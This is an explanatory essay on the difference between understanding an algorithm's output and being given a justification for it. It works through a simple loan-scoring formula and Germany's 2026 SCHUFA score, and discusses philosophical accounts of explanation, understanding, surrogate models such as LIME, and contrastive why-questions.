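# Understanding an algorithm's output and being given a justification for it

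## Four questions behind "why was I refused?"

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use algorithms to score people and help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a donated organ or a benefit payment. A person affected by such a decision may want to understand how the algorithm produced its output. They may also want a justification, meaning reasons to think that the output is probably correct or that the decision based on it is right. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about which of the two affected people need, and about whether one can substitute for the other.

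A very small loan model is enough to pull the two apart. A lender scores every applicant with the rule

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years at current address

where income and debt are in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Ada has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years at her address. That gives 20 − 8 + 4 = 16, so the lender refuses her, and she asks why. She might mean any of four things:

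1. The causal question: what produced the score of 16?
2. The contrastive question: why did the lender refuse her rather than approve her?
3. The epistemic question: why believe that a score of 16 predicts default, that is, failure to repay?
4. The practical question: even if it does, why is it right to refuse her on this basis?

### What the formula settles

An explanation is an account of why something happened or is the case. Ada already has a complete explanation for the causal question, because she has everything that produced the 16: the rule, her three numbers and some arithmetic she can redo on paper.

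Ada could also ask why the weight on years is 2 and not 1. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines a job applicant, Nora, who is rejected by an algorithm, and identifies five stages that together determine the rejection: the training data, the learning process, the resulting function, the list of measured features that represents Nora, and the output for that list. Ada's formula corresponds to the function. If the lender estimated the weights from old loans, the way it did so explains the formula. Ada may reasonably ask for that explanation, but it adds nothing to the explanation of how the formula yields 16 for her.

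Having an explanation is also not quite the same as understanding. Understanding why an outcome came about means grasping how it depends on its causes, and that may take more than hearing the cause. If a clerk told Ada only that her debt had counted against her, she would know one cause of her low score but not whether a slightly smaller debt would have helped. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of.

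A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?", and the alternative, here approval, is called the foil. Answering this question requires one extra fact, the cutoff of 20. Ada fell four points short of it, which partly answers the question, although different changes in her circumstances would each have closed the gap.

The formula can't answer the epistemic question. It contains no repayment records or error rate, and a lender could have written the same rule by choosing the weights at random. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguishes why-questions that request an explanation, which normally presuppose that the thing to be explained is true, from "reason-seeking or epistemic" ones, which request grounds for believing a statement that may be false. For example, if a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic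 and someone asks why, that person wants evidence for the prediction.

Hempel adds that a good answer to an explanation-seeking question also supplies potential grounds for believing the thing explained. This is true in Ada's case, since the arithmetic that explains why she scored 16 is also an excellent reason to believe that she did. But it gives no reason to believe that she will default, which is a separate claim.

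The formula is even less useful for answering the practical question. Even if people with Ada's score do default more often, the lender chose to draw the line at 20 and to count years at an address, and someone could accept every figure and still object to either choice. Years at an address is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, which here is presumably something like steadiness in paying bills. Nothing in the formula shows what that underlying quantity is or why the proxy should count.

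### A published formula and the complaints about it

In March 2026, SCHUFA, the credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, introduced a new score that is close to this example. Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers would be able to calculate it themselves. According to SCHUFA, the score runs from 100 to 999, adds up points for twelve criteria and is the world's first "completely transparent" credit score.

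One of the twelve criteria is time at the current address. SCHUFA's *Age of the current address* lists no points for the first seven months, then 6, rising in yearly steps to 63 in the tenth year, 75 from the fifteenth and 94 from the twentieth. Its only defence of the criterion is that statistics show a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who have lived somewhere only briefly. Ada's lender has given her no such defence. SCHUFA's defence outlines an epistemic justification, but a thin one, because it gives no figure for how much higher the risk is.

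The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband reviewed cases that people had brought to its members' advice centres between March and May. All four questions appear in its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), often mixed together. A consumer in Saxony could not see which factors had lowered their score or how to improve it. Another, with more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695 and so doubted its accuracy. A 22-year-old objected to a system that treats the ordinary circumstances of being young as risk factors. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

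Ada's formula is open to that last complaint, and a list of points per year doesn't answer it. SCHUFA's statistical argument answers it if the consumer doubted that moving house predicts anything, but much less so if the consumer meant that a lender has no business looking at such things. The federation warns that advice centres write up especially striking cases, so they don't show how common each complaint is. But a handful of cases is enough to show that people still ask for a justification after they have been able to see the formula.

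### Two kinds of reason

These questions rest on a distinction in the philosophy of action between normative and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. An explanatory reason for a decision is a consideration that produced it. In people, this is usually a motivating reason, which is something the person took to favour the action and acted on.

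The reason that justifies a decision can differ from the reason that motivated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce obesity in children, which is a normative reason for it. But the government may introduce it because several ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. A citizen who learns about the shares can explain why the tax exists but can't judge from that whether it is a good tax.

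The encyclopedia also distinguishes motivating reasons from explanatory ones. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, which never happened, while the explanatory reason is his belief that she was unfaithful. This distinction doesn't apply to Ada's case because a loan formula has no beliefs or motives. The explanatory reasons for the refusal are her income, her debt and her two years, each with its weight. A normative reason for refusing her would have to be a different kind of fact, for example that people in her position often cannot repay and end up worse off for having borrowed.

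Normative reasons can also be outweighed. The encyclopedia distinguishes a reason that counts in favour of an action from the verdict when all the reasons are considered. If short stays do predict default, the lender has some reason to count them. But counting them burdens people who are young or who moved for work. Whether the lender is right to do so depends on which consideration is stronger, and evidence about default rates can't settle that alone.

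"Justification" therefore has an epistemic and a practical sense, and writers on AI do not always mean the same one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites an epistemic definition, on which an explanation answers how the system arrived at its prediction and a justification answers why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel, likewise equates justified decisions with those of a well-tested, reliable system. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by contrast, a justification explains why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it was made. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, by Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), is closest to the practical sense, since it treats a justification as giving reasons that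 aim to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it.

The difference matters most when a prediction is accurate. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a model that estimates when a patient will die. Strong evidence that the estimate is accurate would be an epistemic justification for believing it. Whether doctors should tell the patient is a separate question that depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy.

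### When nobody can read the formula

Ada's lender uses a rule that fits on one line. Many real systems are opaque models, which means people cannot understand why they produced one output rather than another, either because the calculation is too large to follow or because the owner keeps it secret. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to describe such models from outside. Most work post hoc, which means they produce their description after the output and play no part in producing the output itself.

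A feature attribution divides an output among the inputs. Tajouri and colleagues describe a credit model that outputs a probability of default, which is 0.4 on average. One applicant's low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, so the model outputs 0.8 and the applicant is refused. Each input's share depends on the starting point. Ada's score splits most simply into 20 for income, −8 for debt and 4 for years at her address. If the average applicant had an income of 50, a debt of 10 and six years at one address, and so scored 29, Ada's split measured from that average would be −5 for income, 0 for debt and −8 for years at her address.

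A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to a complex one to describe its behaviour. The best-known method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of an applicant's details, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Babic and colleagues point out that a straight line can touch a curve at one place without following it elsewhere, so the weights that describe one refused applicant's case will not carry over to the next. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and whether surrogates are faithful is still disputed.

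A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ to change the output. For example, if Ada's debt had been 5 instead of 10, she would have scored 20 and got the loan.

Statements like that last one are useful for recourse, which is what a person can change to get a different decision next time. Contestability, by contrast, means that an affected person has information they can use to demand that someone review or revoke a past decision. If Ada has really lived in her flat for four years and the lender's file has the date wrong, her true score is 20, and she has a case against the refusal she already received. One consumer in the vzbv cases had a similar problem with the recorded age of an address, and reported that SCHUFA would correct it only after seeing an official certificate that cost money.

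*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly divides explanations into factual, normative, actionable and institutional ones, and argues that giving one kind does not automatically provide the others. Institutional explanations, which identify who approved a judgment and who supervises that person, are a useful addition to Ada's list. The scheme has no separate category for her doubt about whether the score predicts default, so a lender could provide all four kinds of explanation for a formula that predicts nothing.

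### Understanding without justification, and the reverse

A person can fully understand an output and still be right to reject it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing a queue for donor organs. It relies on accepted medical and social factors and weighs them properly, except that driving a red sports car cuts a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth. A patient who drives one can see exactly what happened and that the cut has no justification. The explanation is still useful here, because it lets the patient identify the fault.

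Aspirin illustrates the reverse case. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses the ethicist Alex John London's argument that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Patients still had good grounds to take it, because it worked. Buijsman objects that a drug is not a decision, and that a doctor can still explain the choice to prescribe it. That is a fair limit on the analogy, but the doctor would cite evidence that the drug works, and a patient can accept that evidence without understanding how it relieves pain.

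The same could hold for a loan model. Suppose an opaque model refuses Ada a loan, and independent auditors show her that, year after year, applicants with outputs like hers have defaulted far more often than others. She would then have good reason to believe the prediction without knowing how her details led to it. That would not settle whether the lender may refuse her on that basis.

### The competing views

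Researchers disagree about which of Ada's questions matters most, and so about what she should get. Some give priority to understanding, by which they mean grasping how the output depends on what produced it. Kasirzadeh takes a similar position but wants a wider range of explanations, and argues that pointing to influential features does not explain why anyone should trust the prediction. Others narrow the task to explaining why a person received one decision rather than the one they wanted.

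Babic and colleagues reject the priority of understanding, arguing that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even when nobody can explain it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues instead that the ability to explain decisions is ultimately what matters, and that AI should not largely replace human decision-making. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that affected people should get both an explanation of how the system works and a justification that covers its purpose and the rationale for using it. All three positions involve a dispute that the drinks tax already raises, over whether a reason that played no part in producing a decision can justify it to the person it affects.

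## Understanding as a grasp of what produced the output

If Ada has only the clerk's remark that her debt counted against her, anyone who thinks people affected by an algorithm's output need to understand it has to say what she is missing. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem since the 1940s, mostly using examples such as eclipses, fires and rusting metal, and most of their answers also apply to a loan formula.

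### Deriving the refusal

Hempel's answer was that she lacks a derivation. In his deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"), an explanation is an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular circumstances. The conclusion describes what happened, it must follow logically from the premises, and every statement must be true. To explain why a metal bar rusted, someone would combine the moisture in the air and the composition of the bar with a law connecting both to rust. Ada's refusal fits the same pattern:

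- Law 1: the lender gives every applicant the score 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years at current address.
- Law 2: the lender refuses every applicant who scores below 20.
- Circumstances: Ada has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years at her address.
- Conclusion: the lender refuses Ada.

A lender's rules are not laws of nature, and Hempel required a law to be general rather than a summary of particular facts. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez uses this requirement against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who think Hempel's model can explain the output of a deep neural network, which has many layers of simple connected units. Their derivation would list every weight in the network, and they argue that its length makes it harder to follow but no less of an explanation. Páez replies that a trained network is a custom-made device with a single purpose, so a list of its weights only states particular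 facts. Ada's derivation survives this objection better than it might seem to, because the lender's rule covers anyone who applies, even if the lender could change it.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify such a derivation for a network, since many settings of the weights predict almost equally well. This is less convincing, because although the training data may leave the choice of weights open, once training ends the owner has a file with one setting and can read it. Working out what the numbers mean is much harder. Each input passes through layers of nonlinear steps, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the others, whereas in Ada's formula a thousand euros less debt always adds 0.8 points.

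A valid derivation can also fail to explain its conclusion because it runs from effect to cause. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa mentions the standard example of a flagpole. Someone who knows the angle of the sun can deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, we can deduce Ada's income from the rule, her score of 16, her debt and her two years. Since 0.5 × income = 16 + 8 − 4 = 20, her income must be 40, or 40,000 euros, but her credit score isn't the reason she earns that much.

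Hempel liked derivations because anyone can check them. He distrusted understanding as a standard because philosophers of his time mostly meant a feeling by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes his complaint that a poor explanation may still give someone "a sense of having attained some understanding". A conspiracy theory can produce this feeling, and so can a friendly refusal letter that gives the wrong reason. Michael Friedman answered that knowledge also has a psychological component, belief, and nobody concludes that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt later separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient. People often feel, for example, that they understand how a helicopter stays up when they are badly wrong about it.

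### Causes and what-if questions

Causal accounts solve the problem of direction. Wesley Salmon held that people understand an event by grasping the causal relations behind it, and that statistical regularities matter mainly as evidence of causes. Peter Lipton, quoted in Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, held that moving from knowing that something happened to understanding why takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Ada's income helped cause her score, but not the reverse, so only the derivation of her score from her income is explanatory.

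But "cause" suggests pushing and pulling, and many explanations involve neither. In Jaegwon Kim's example, Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, although his death exerted no force on her. Kim proposed that explanations track dependence, of which causal dependence is only one kind. Ada's case needs this wider notion because her score depends on her three numbers by arithmetic, and a score below 20 counts as a refusal under the lender's rules. Grimm regards the choice between a broad sense of "cause" and the word "dependence" as terminological.

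James Woodward's work supplies a test for whether someone has grasped a dependence: can they answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" If Ada's debt had been 9, she would have scored 16.8 and the lender would still have refused her. With an income of 48 she would have scored exactly 20. An income of 44 and one more year at her address would also have been enough. The clerk's remark about her debt doesn't let her work out any of this. (Which of several true causes an explanation should mention is a separate problem.)

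Ada might learn the same dependences without anyone explaining them. Lipton pointed out that people pick up causal knowledge from handling things, and that a moving model of the planets can show someone why Mars appears to go backwards even if they can't put it into words. An online calculator with a slider for each input would do something similar for Ada. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, doubts that tinkering teaches people much, because it only supports generalisations from a few trials. If Ada tries debts of 10, 9 and 8 and sees scores of 16, 16.8 and 17.6, she will guess that each further step adds 0.8. She is right, but only because this formula has no jumps, which she can't learn from the slider.

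### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

Khalifa takes the most deflationary view. He thinks philosophers need no further theory of understanding, because whatever they want to say about it already follows from an account of how people know explanations. On the account he sketches, understanding why something happened means knowing that the explanation's premises are true, that the thing to be explained is true, and what correctly links them. Ada knows her own figures and that the lender refused her, and the link is the rule with its cutoff. Someone who knows the link in more detail, or knows more explanations, understands more.

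Grimm agrees that understanding is knowledge but denies that it consists in knowing that a sentence is true. He compares it with arithmetic. A person who relies on a calculator for 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth but hasn't seen that it must be true, even if the calculator also displays the word "necessarily". Similarly, one person may simply accept "because of your debt", while another sees how the score would change if the debt did. Grimm says that both know the cause, but only the second, who sees how the two are related, has understanding.

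This kind of grasp comes in degrees. A cook who knows that chopping onions makes her eyes water has some understanding of why they are watering. A chemist who knows which sulfur compounds are responsible can also predict which other vegetables would have the same effect. Grimm would not say that the cook fails to understand, because if understanding required chemistry, it could just as easily require basic physics, and then hardly anyone would understand anything. Ada, who has the formula, is in the cook's position. Like the chemist, an employee who knows how the lender estimated the weights can answer further questions, such as what the weight on debt would have been if the lender had used loans from a recession.

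Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a formal logic for these degrees, with levels that run from minimal to ideal understanding and a way to express that one person understands why something is so better than another does. Each explanation gets a grade. If explanation t has grade gr(t) and explanation s has grade gr(s), and both grades are above zero, then the combined explanation "t or s" must satisfy

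gr(t + s) < min{gr(t), gr(s)}

so it ranks below both. Wei's example is a forest fire that someone puts down to lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line. The list covers every possibility without identifying the one that started the fire. A refusal letter saying that "your income, your debt or your address history" was insufficient has the same defect. Wei's logic leaves open what makes one standard of explanation more demanding than another, so it can't settle whether Ada needs to know how the lender estimated the weights.

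### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills denies that knowing the explanation is enough. In *Understanding Why* (2016) she argues that a person who understands why something is so has a kind of intellectual control over the reasons for it. Such a person believes that the thing is so and believes the correct reason why, and in the right circumstances can also do six things. If Ada understands why the lender refused her, she should be able to:

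1. Follow an explanation that someone else gives. When the clerk writes out 20 − 8 + 4 = 16 and points to the cutoff, she can see how each step leads to the next.
2. Explain the matter in her own words. She can tell her sister that her income earned her 20 points, that the debt took 8 of them away, and that two years at her address won back only 4.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. If she had only her three figures and the lender's rule, she could work out that the lender would refuse her.
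4. Draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Her brother has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and one year at his address. She can work out that he would score 25 − 8 + 2 = 19 and that the lender would refuse him too.
5. Give the right reason when she has only the conclusion. If someone asks why the lender refused her, she cites her figures and the rule, and not her age or her surname.
6. Give the right reason in a similar case. The lender refused a neighbour who earns 60, owes 20 and has been at her address for two years. Ada can explain that the income brought 30 points but the debt cost 16, which left the neighbour on 18.

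With only the clerk's remark about her debt, Ada could perhaps follow and repeat an explanation in a weak sense. She would fail on her brother's case and have to guess about the neighbour's. With the formula she can do all six, if she is comfortable with a weighted sum. Hills's conditions are therefore fairly demanding, but a person can meet them without knowing about statistics, default rates or why the lender chose this rule.

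### Learning the cause from someone else

The main argument for treating understanding as more than knowledge starts from what people learn by being told. Duncan Pritchard describes a child whose house has burned down. The fire chief tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the child believes it. Because the chief is a reliable source, the child knows that the house burned down because of the wiring. But the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he knows why the house burned down without understanding why.

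Hills gives a parallel example. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone learns this from an authority they rightly trust. If a friend then asks whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions, this person may be unable to answer. Hills explains this by arguing that understanding is an ability, and that people usually can't pass on an ability by describing it. If that is right, no letter could give Ada understanding just by stating the cause of her refusal, however accurately.

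Khalifa responds to a similar case from Mark Newman. A woman has memorised that a difference in air pressure above and below a plane's wing explains why the plane can fly, but she stares blankly when someone asks about a hang-glider. Khalifa thinks she only lacks more knowledge. She doesn't know that a pressure difference also explains why the hang-glider flies, and she probably has only a vague idea of what links the pressure to the flight. He says abilities have a role, but only those people need anyway to know a correct explanation, such as the ability to tell it apart from incorrect ones.

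In *Understanding*, Sullivan (2018) also concedes that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why. She denies that this makes understanding a practical skill like swimming. Ordinary knowledge takes ability too. Someone who knows that a traffic light is red would have noticed if it had been green. If the abilities in Hills's list are of this everyday kind, they don't distinguish understanding from knowledge.

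Grimm argues that if the child grasps that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he understands a little, though much less than the fire chief. If he doesn't grasp even that, it is doubtful that he believes what the chief told him; he may only be ready to repeat it. Either way, the case doesn't show knowledge of a cause without any understanding. Grimm has also pointed out that telling someone a cause sometimes makes them understand at once, as when a friend arrives late and says "traffic".

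These replies answer the claim that understanding can't be a kind of knowledge fairly well, but they do much less to show that refusal letters give applicants understanding. "Traffic" works as an explanation for being late because nearly everyone knows how traffic delays people, while far fewer people have seen a scoring formula. Both camps would agree that an applicant who is told "your debt was too high" but can't say what effect a smaller debt would have had understands very little. They disagree only about whether to call the missing part knowledge or ability.

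Luck gives another reason to keep the two apart. Suppose ten websites each claim to reveal the lender's formula, nine are wrong, and Ada happens to open the one that is right. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know the formula, because she found it by luck. But she can now answer every what-if question correctly, and Pritchard and Hills hold that this kind of luck is compatible with understanding. Grimm and Khalifa deny that someone can have understanding without knowledge in such a case. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, sides with Pritchard and Hills, and argues that knowledge depends on how someone came to a belief, while understanding depends on what the person has achieved.

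### Testing whether someone understands a system

Researchers who build explanation tools need a way to tell whether a tool works, even while this dispute is unresolved. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that, for practical purposes, understanding be treated as a set of abilities. They don't claim that this is what understanding ultimately is. They identify six groups of abilities and arrange them in a rough pyramid, with the more demanding ones towards the top. The example of Ada's lender makes it easy to devise a test for each group.

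| Ability | What it takes | A test with Ada's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Know what an output refers to | Say whether 16 is a score, a rank or a percentage |
| Assessing | Judge when something about the system is inadequate | Notice that a score based on 40 years at one address can't be right for a 25-year-old |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | Work out the decision for an income of 60, a debt of 25 and three years (a score of 16, so a refusal) |
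| Intervening | Find a change that brings about a wanted result | Get an applicant from 17 to 20, for example with 6,000 euros more income |
| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe how the system works | Say why two applicants with the same income got different scores |
| Designing | Specify a whole system that meets given requirements | Write a scoring rule that meets stated targets for accuracy and fairness |

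Researchers had already tested for most of these. Piltaver and colleagues gave people a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and asked which details of a case would have to change for the tree to classify it differently. Huysmans and colleagues had 51 graduate business students solve credit-scoring problems with rules in several formats. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or written rules. Páez notes, however, that the formats were very simple and that business students are not a typical group. Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested designing, which is usually too hard for participants.

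People could pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. A parrot can repeat an explanation, and someone who guesses between "approve" and "refuse" will be right half the time. Speith and colleagues answer that such tests are badly designed, and recommend asking people to reformulate the explanation and to predict a range of hypothetical cases. Ten cases are enough, since a person who flips a coin for each will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. They also want to rule out self-reports, which can't distinguish a sense of understanding from the ability itself. This rule applies Hempel's distrust of the feeling of understanding to experiments. It matters most when the explainer and the listener have opposed interests, because a lender that wants fewer complaints has some reason to produce the feeling without the ability.

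Maya Krishnan raises a different objection. She thinks abilities like these result from being able to interpret a system but aren't what interpreting it consists in. Speith and colleagues more or less grant this, since a person who can't speak may understand a system without being able to explain it to anyone. They claim only that abilities are a good enough stand-in to guide research.

Assessing differs from the other items in Speith and colleagues' list. It is near the bottom of their pyramid, but someone who can explain an output in full may still be unable to judge whether it was appropriate. Their main example is April, a job applicant whom a hiring system ranks too low for an interview. A list of the details that counted against her may not be enough for her to judge whether the ranking was appropriate. If it isn't obvious why those details should count, Speith and colleagues say, she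 may also need reasons why they are adequate criteria. So even though their account starts from understanding, it sometimes requires reasons that a grasp of causes doesn't provide.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

Hempel and Khalifa both hold that a correct explanation must be true, which is hard to deny in simple cases. If wiring burned down a house and the owner blames an arsonist, the owner does not understand why it burned down. People also withdraw claims to understanding when they discover a mistake, as when a student says after a bad exam, "I thought I understood this."

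Catherine Elgin argues that this standard would rule out much of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives two of her examples. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes is strictly wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child understands evolution better than someone who denies it. Copernicus was wrong that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but his theory was still a major advance on Ptolemy's. Elgin calls helpful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and says that a model can be "true enough" when it departs from the facts only in ways that don't matter for the purpose at hand.

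Elgin's examples concern whole subjects, such as evolution or the motion of the planets. Most philosophers still insist on truth when the question is why one particular thing happened, which is what Ada is asking. Páez challenges this too. An engineer investigating a collapsed bridge will use Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false, but it would be absurd to say that she can't understand why the bridge fell.

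Pritchard has a good reply to such examples. A scientist who uses the ideal gas law need not believe that any real gas obeys it exactly. She accepts it as an idealization and has no false belief about gases. Likewise, the engineer can correctly believe that Newton's laws are accurate enough for bridges. A scientist who took the gas law as literally true would have a defective understanding of gases. So a simplification can help people understand, but only if they know it is one and have some idea of where it fails. Otherwise they may have only what Wayne Riggs calls intelligibility, a picture that is coherent whether or not it fits the facts.

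Páez applies Elgin's idea to opaque models. He argues that nobody can give a true explanation, in the traditional sense, of a particular decision by such a model, and that researchers should therefore aim for understanding instead of insisting on truth. A surrogate model would work like an underground map, which distorts the distances but must get the lines, stations and interchanges right. For Páez, a good surrogate has to fit the original closely, come with enough information about its limits, and be comprehensible to the people who will use it. His premise that a true explanation is impossible is probably too strong. Speith and colleagues mention a project that tries to reverse engineer a neural network well enough to rebuild it by setting its weights by hand, which would make little sense if a true account were impossible. But his argument doesn't depend on that premise, because a true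 account that runs to millions of numbers would be no use to Ada.

### Where a surrogate goes wrong

A surrogate can be accurate near one case and inaccurate further away. Suppose an opaque model subtracts x² points for debt, where x is the debt in tens of thousands of euros. Ben owes 30,000 euros, so x = 3 and he loses 9 points. LIME, a method that describes a complex model near one case with a weighted sum, would fit a straight line to this curve around x = 3, and the line 6x − 9 is a close fit there. For a debt of 31,000 euros, the curve gives 9.61 and the line gives 9.6. For a debt of 60,000 euros, the curve gives 36 and the line gives 27. The difference is always (x − 3)², so the line is nearly perfect for people with debts close to Ben's but rapidly becomes less accurate as debts get further from his.

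It can also mislead Ben himself. Someone reading the line would tell him that each 10,000 euros of debt costs him about 6 points, which is good advice if he is considering paying off 1,000. But suppose he is 12 points short of approval. According to the line, paying off 20,000 euros would take his penalty from 9 to −3 and gain him the 12 points he needs. His actual penalty under the model would fall only to 1, so he would gain 8 points and the lender would refuse him again.

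LIME fits a line to a spread of altered cases rather than computing that exact line, and the result can depend on how the cases are spread. The line through the curve at x = 3 and x = 4 has a slope of 7, and the line through x = 3 and x = 6 has a slope of 9. Ben could therefore appear to lose 6, 7 or 9 points per 10,000 euros of debt, although neither he nor the model has changed.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the general objection that "Explanations must be wrong." As Páez reports her argument, a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would be identical to it, so nobody would need both. This shows that a simpler surrogate must differ from the model somewhere, but not that everything people learn from it is false. The tangent to x² at x = 3, for example, touches the curve only at that point, but it gives the correct slope there, which is 6. Ben is harmed because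 he doesn't know how far he can rely on the surrogate. *Explaining Explanations in AI* makes the same complaint about local approximations, which it calls "at worst misleading" for people who don't understand their limits.

A surrogate can even get every output right and still be wrong about what produced them. Suppose that every applicant in the lender's records happens to owe exactly a quarter of their income, as Ada does. Then 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt comes to 0.3 × income, and the rule

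score = 0.3 × income + 2 × years at current address

reproduces every score on file. For Ada it gives 12 + 4 = 16, with no mention of debt. But if she paid her debt down from 10 to 5, the real formula would give her 20 and the surrogate would still give 16. Someone using the surrogate would predict past decisions perfectly and fail Woodward's what-if test on a change that would have got Ada her loan. LIME would avoid this particular mistake if it altered debt and income separately, but a surrogate that someone fits only to real applicants could easily make it.

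Páez himself has reservations about LIME. In *The Pragmatic Turn* he distinguishes understanding a mechanism from understanding a function. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed (mechanism) and because its owner wanted to wake up at seven (function). Methods that only compare inputs with outputs, as LIME does, offer functional understanding, and Páez compares relying on that to trusting an oracle. He prefers surrogates that describe the model's behavior over a wider range, because understanding one decision requires some understanding of the model that made it. His later *Axe the X in XAI* measures understanding by how successfully a person uses the system. This measure fits a loan officer quite well but fits Ada less well, because she doesn't use the system, and what counts as success for her depends on whether she wants to predict the next decision, change it or dispute the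 last one.

### Understanding the model and understanding borrowers

So far the discussion has been about understanding the lender's model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that people can sometimes use a model to understand the part of the world it predicts, even if the model is opaque. The main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. Link uncertainty is fairly low for a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs, because doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to disease. It is high for a network meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, because there is little independent evidence of how the two would be connected.

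Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this depends on what "understanding" means. They accept that an opaque model can improve someone's understanding of a phenomenon in a weak sense. But if understanding requires grasping an explanation, they argue, then a poor understanding of the model limits what anyone can learn from it about the world. The skin cancer network illustrates their point. It may support the belief that some visible feature of a mole indicates cancer, but a doctor who can't tell which feature the network uses has not learned why this mole is dangerous.

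Páez adds a practical reason to examine how a model works internally. A model can learn patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future, and a good record of predictions doesn't reveal which patterns those are. Someone who knows which patterns the model relies on can at least ask whether they are likely to last.

Ada's formula has the opposite problem from the skin cancer network. She can understand the model completely and still have no idea why people default. Perhaps people who have just moved miss payments because their bills go to the old address. Perhaps insecure work makes people both move and default, or perhaps the pattern was a coincidence in the years the lender's data covers. The formula is the same in all three cases, and so are Ada's answers about how her score would change. But if people default because their bills go astray, she could remove the risk by having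 her mail forwarded, and her score would still be 16.

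## Contrastive explanation: why this output rather than another

Ada's income, her debt, her two years at one address, the weights and the cutoff all helped to produce her refusal, and each has its own causes. *Causal Explanation*, by the philosopher David Lewis, describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, among other things. Earlier causes include the building of the road, the driver's upbringing and his grandmother's birth. A complete list would be enormous, and people who ask about the crash want only the part that concerns them, such as the drinking for the police or the corner for a road engineer.

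Many philosophers conclude that an explanation answers a particular person's question, and that the question usually has an unspoken foil (an alternative to what happened), which determines which causes belong in the answer. Buijsman quotes an example from Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That explains why he didn't eat the food, but Lipton wanted to know why he hadn't left it on his plate.

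### Topic, contrast class and relevance

The best-known theory of this kind comes from van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He holds that an explanation is an answer, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. On his account a why-question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the person asks about, for example that the lender refused Ada.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, for example that the lender refused her and that it approved her.
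- The relevance relation settles what sort of consideration counts as a reason. Ada might want the steps that led to her score, or she might want the purpose of counting years at an address.

A direct answer has the form "this, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". It is true only if the topic and A are true and every other member of the class is false. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul is ill if both are ill. Similarly, if Ada asks why the lender refused her rather than her neighbour who scored 18, the clerk should correct the question instead of answering it, because the lender refused the neighbour too.

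Changing the contrast class changes the answer. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, van Fraassen suggests answering that Eve offered him an apple. Someone who asks why Adam ate it rather than refusing it wants to know his motives. Changing the relevance relation also changes the answer. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the mechanism, that the heart pumps it, or the function, that it brings oxygen to the tissues.

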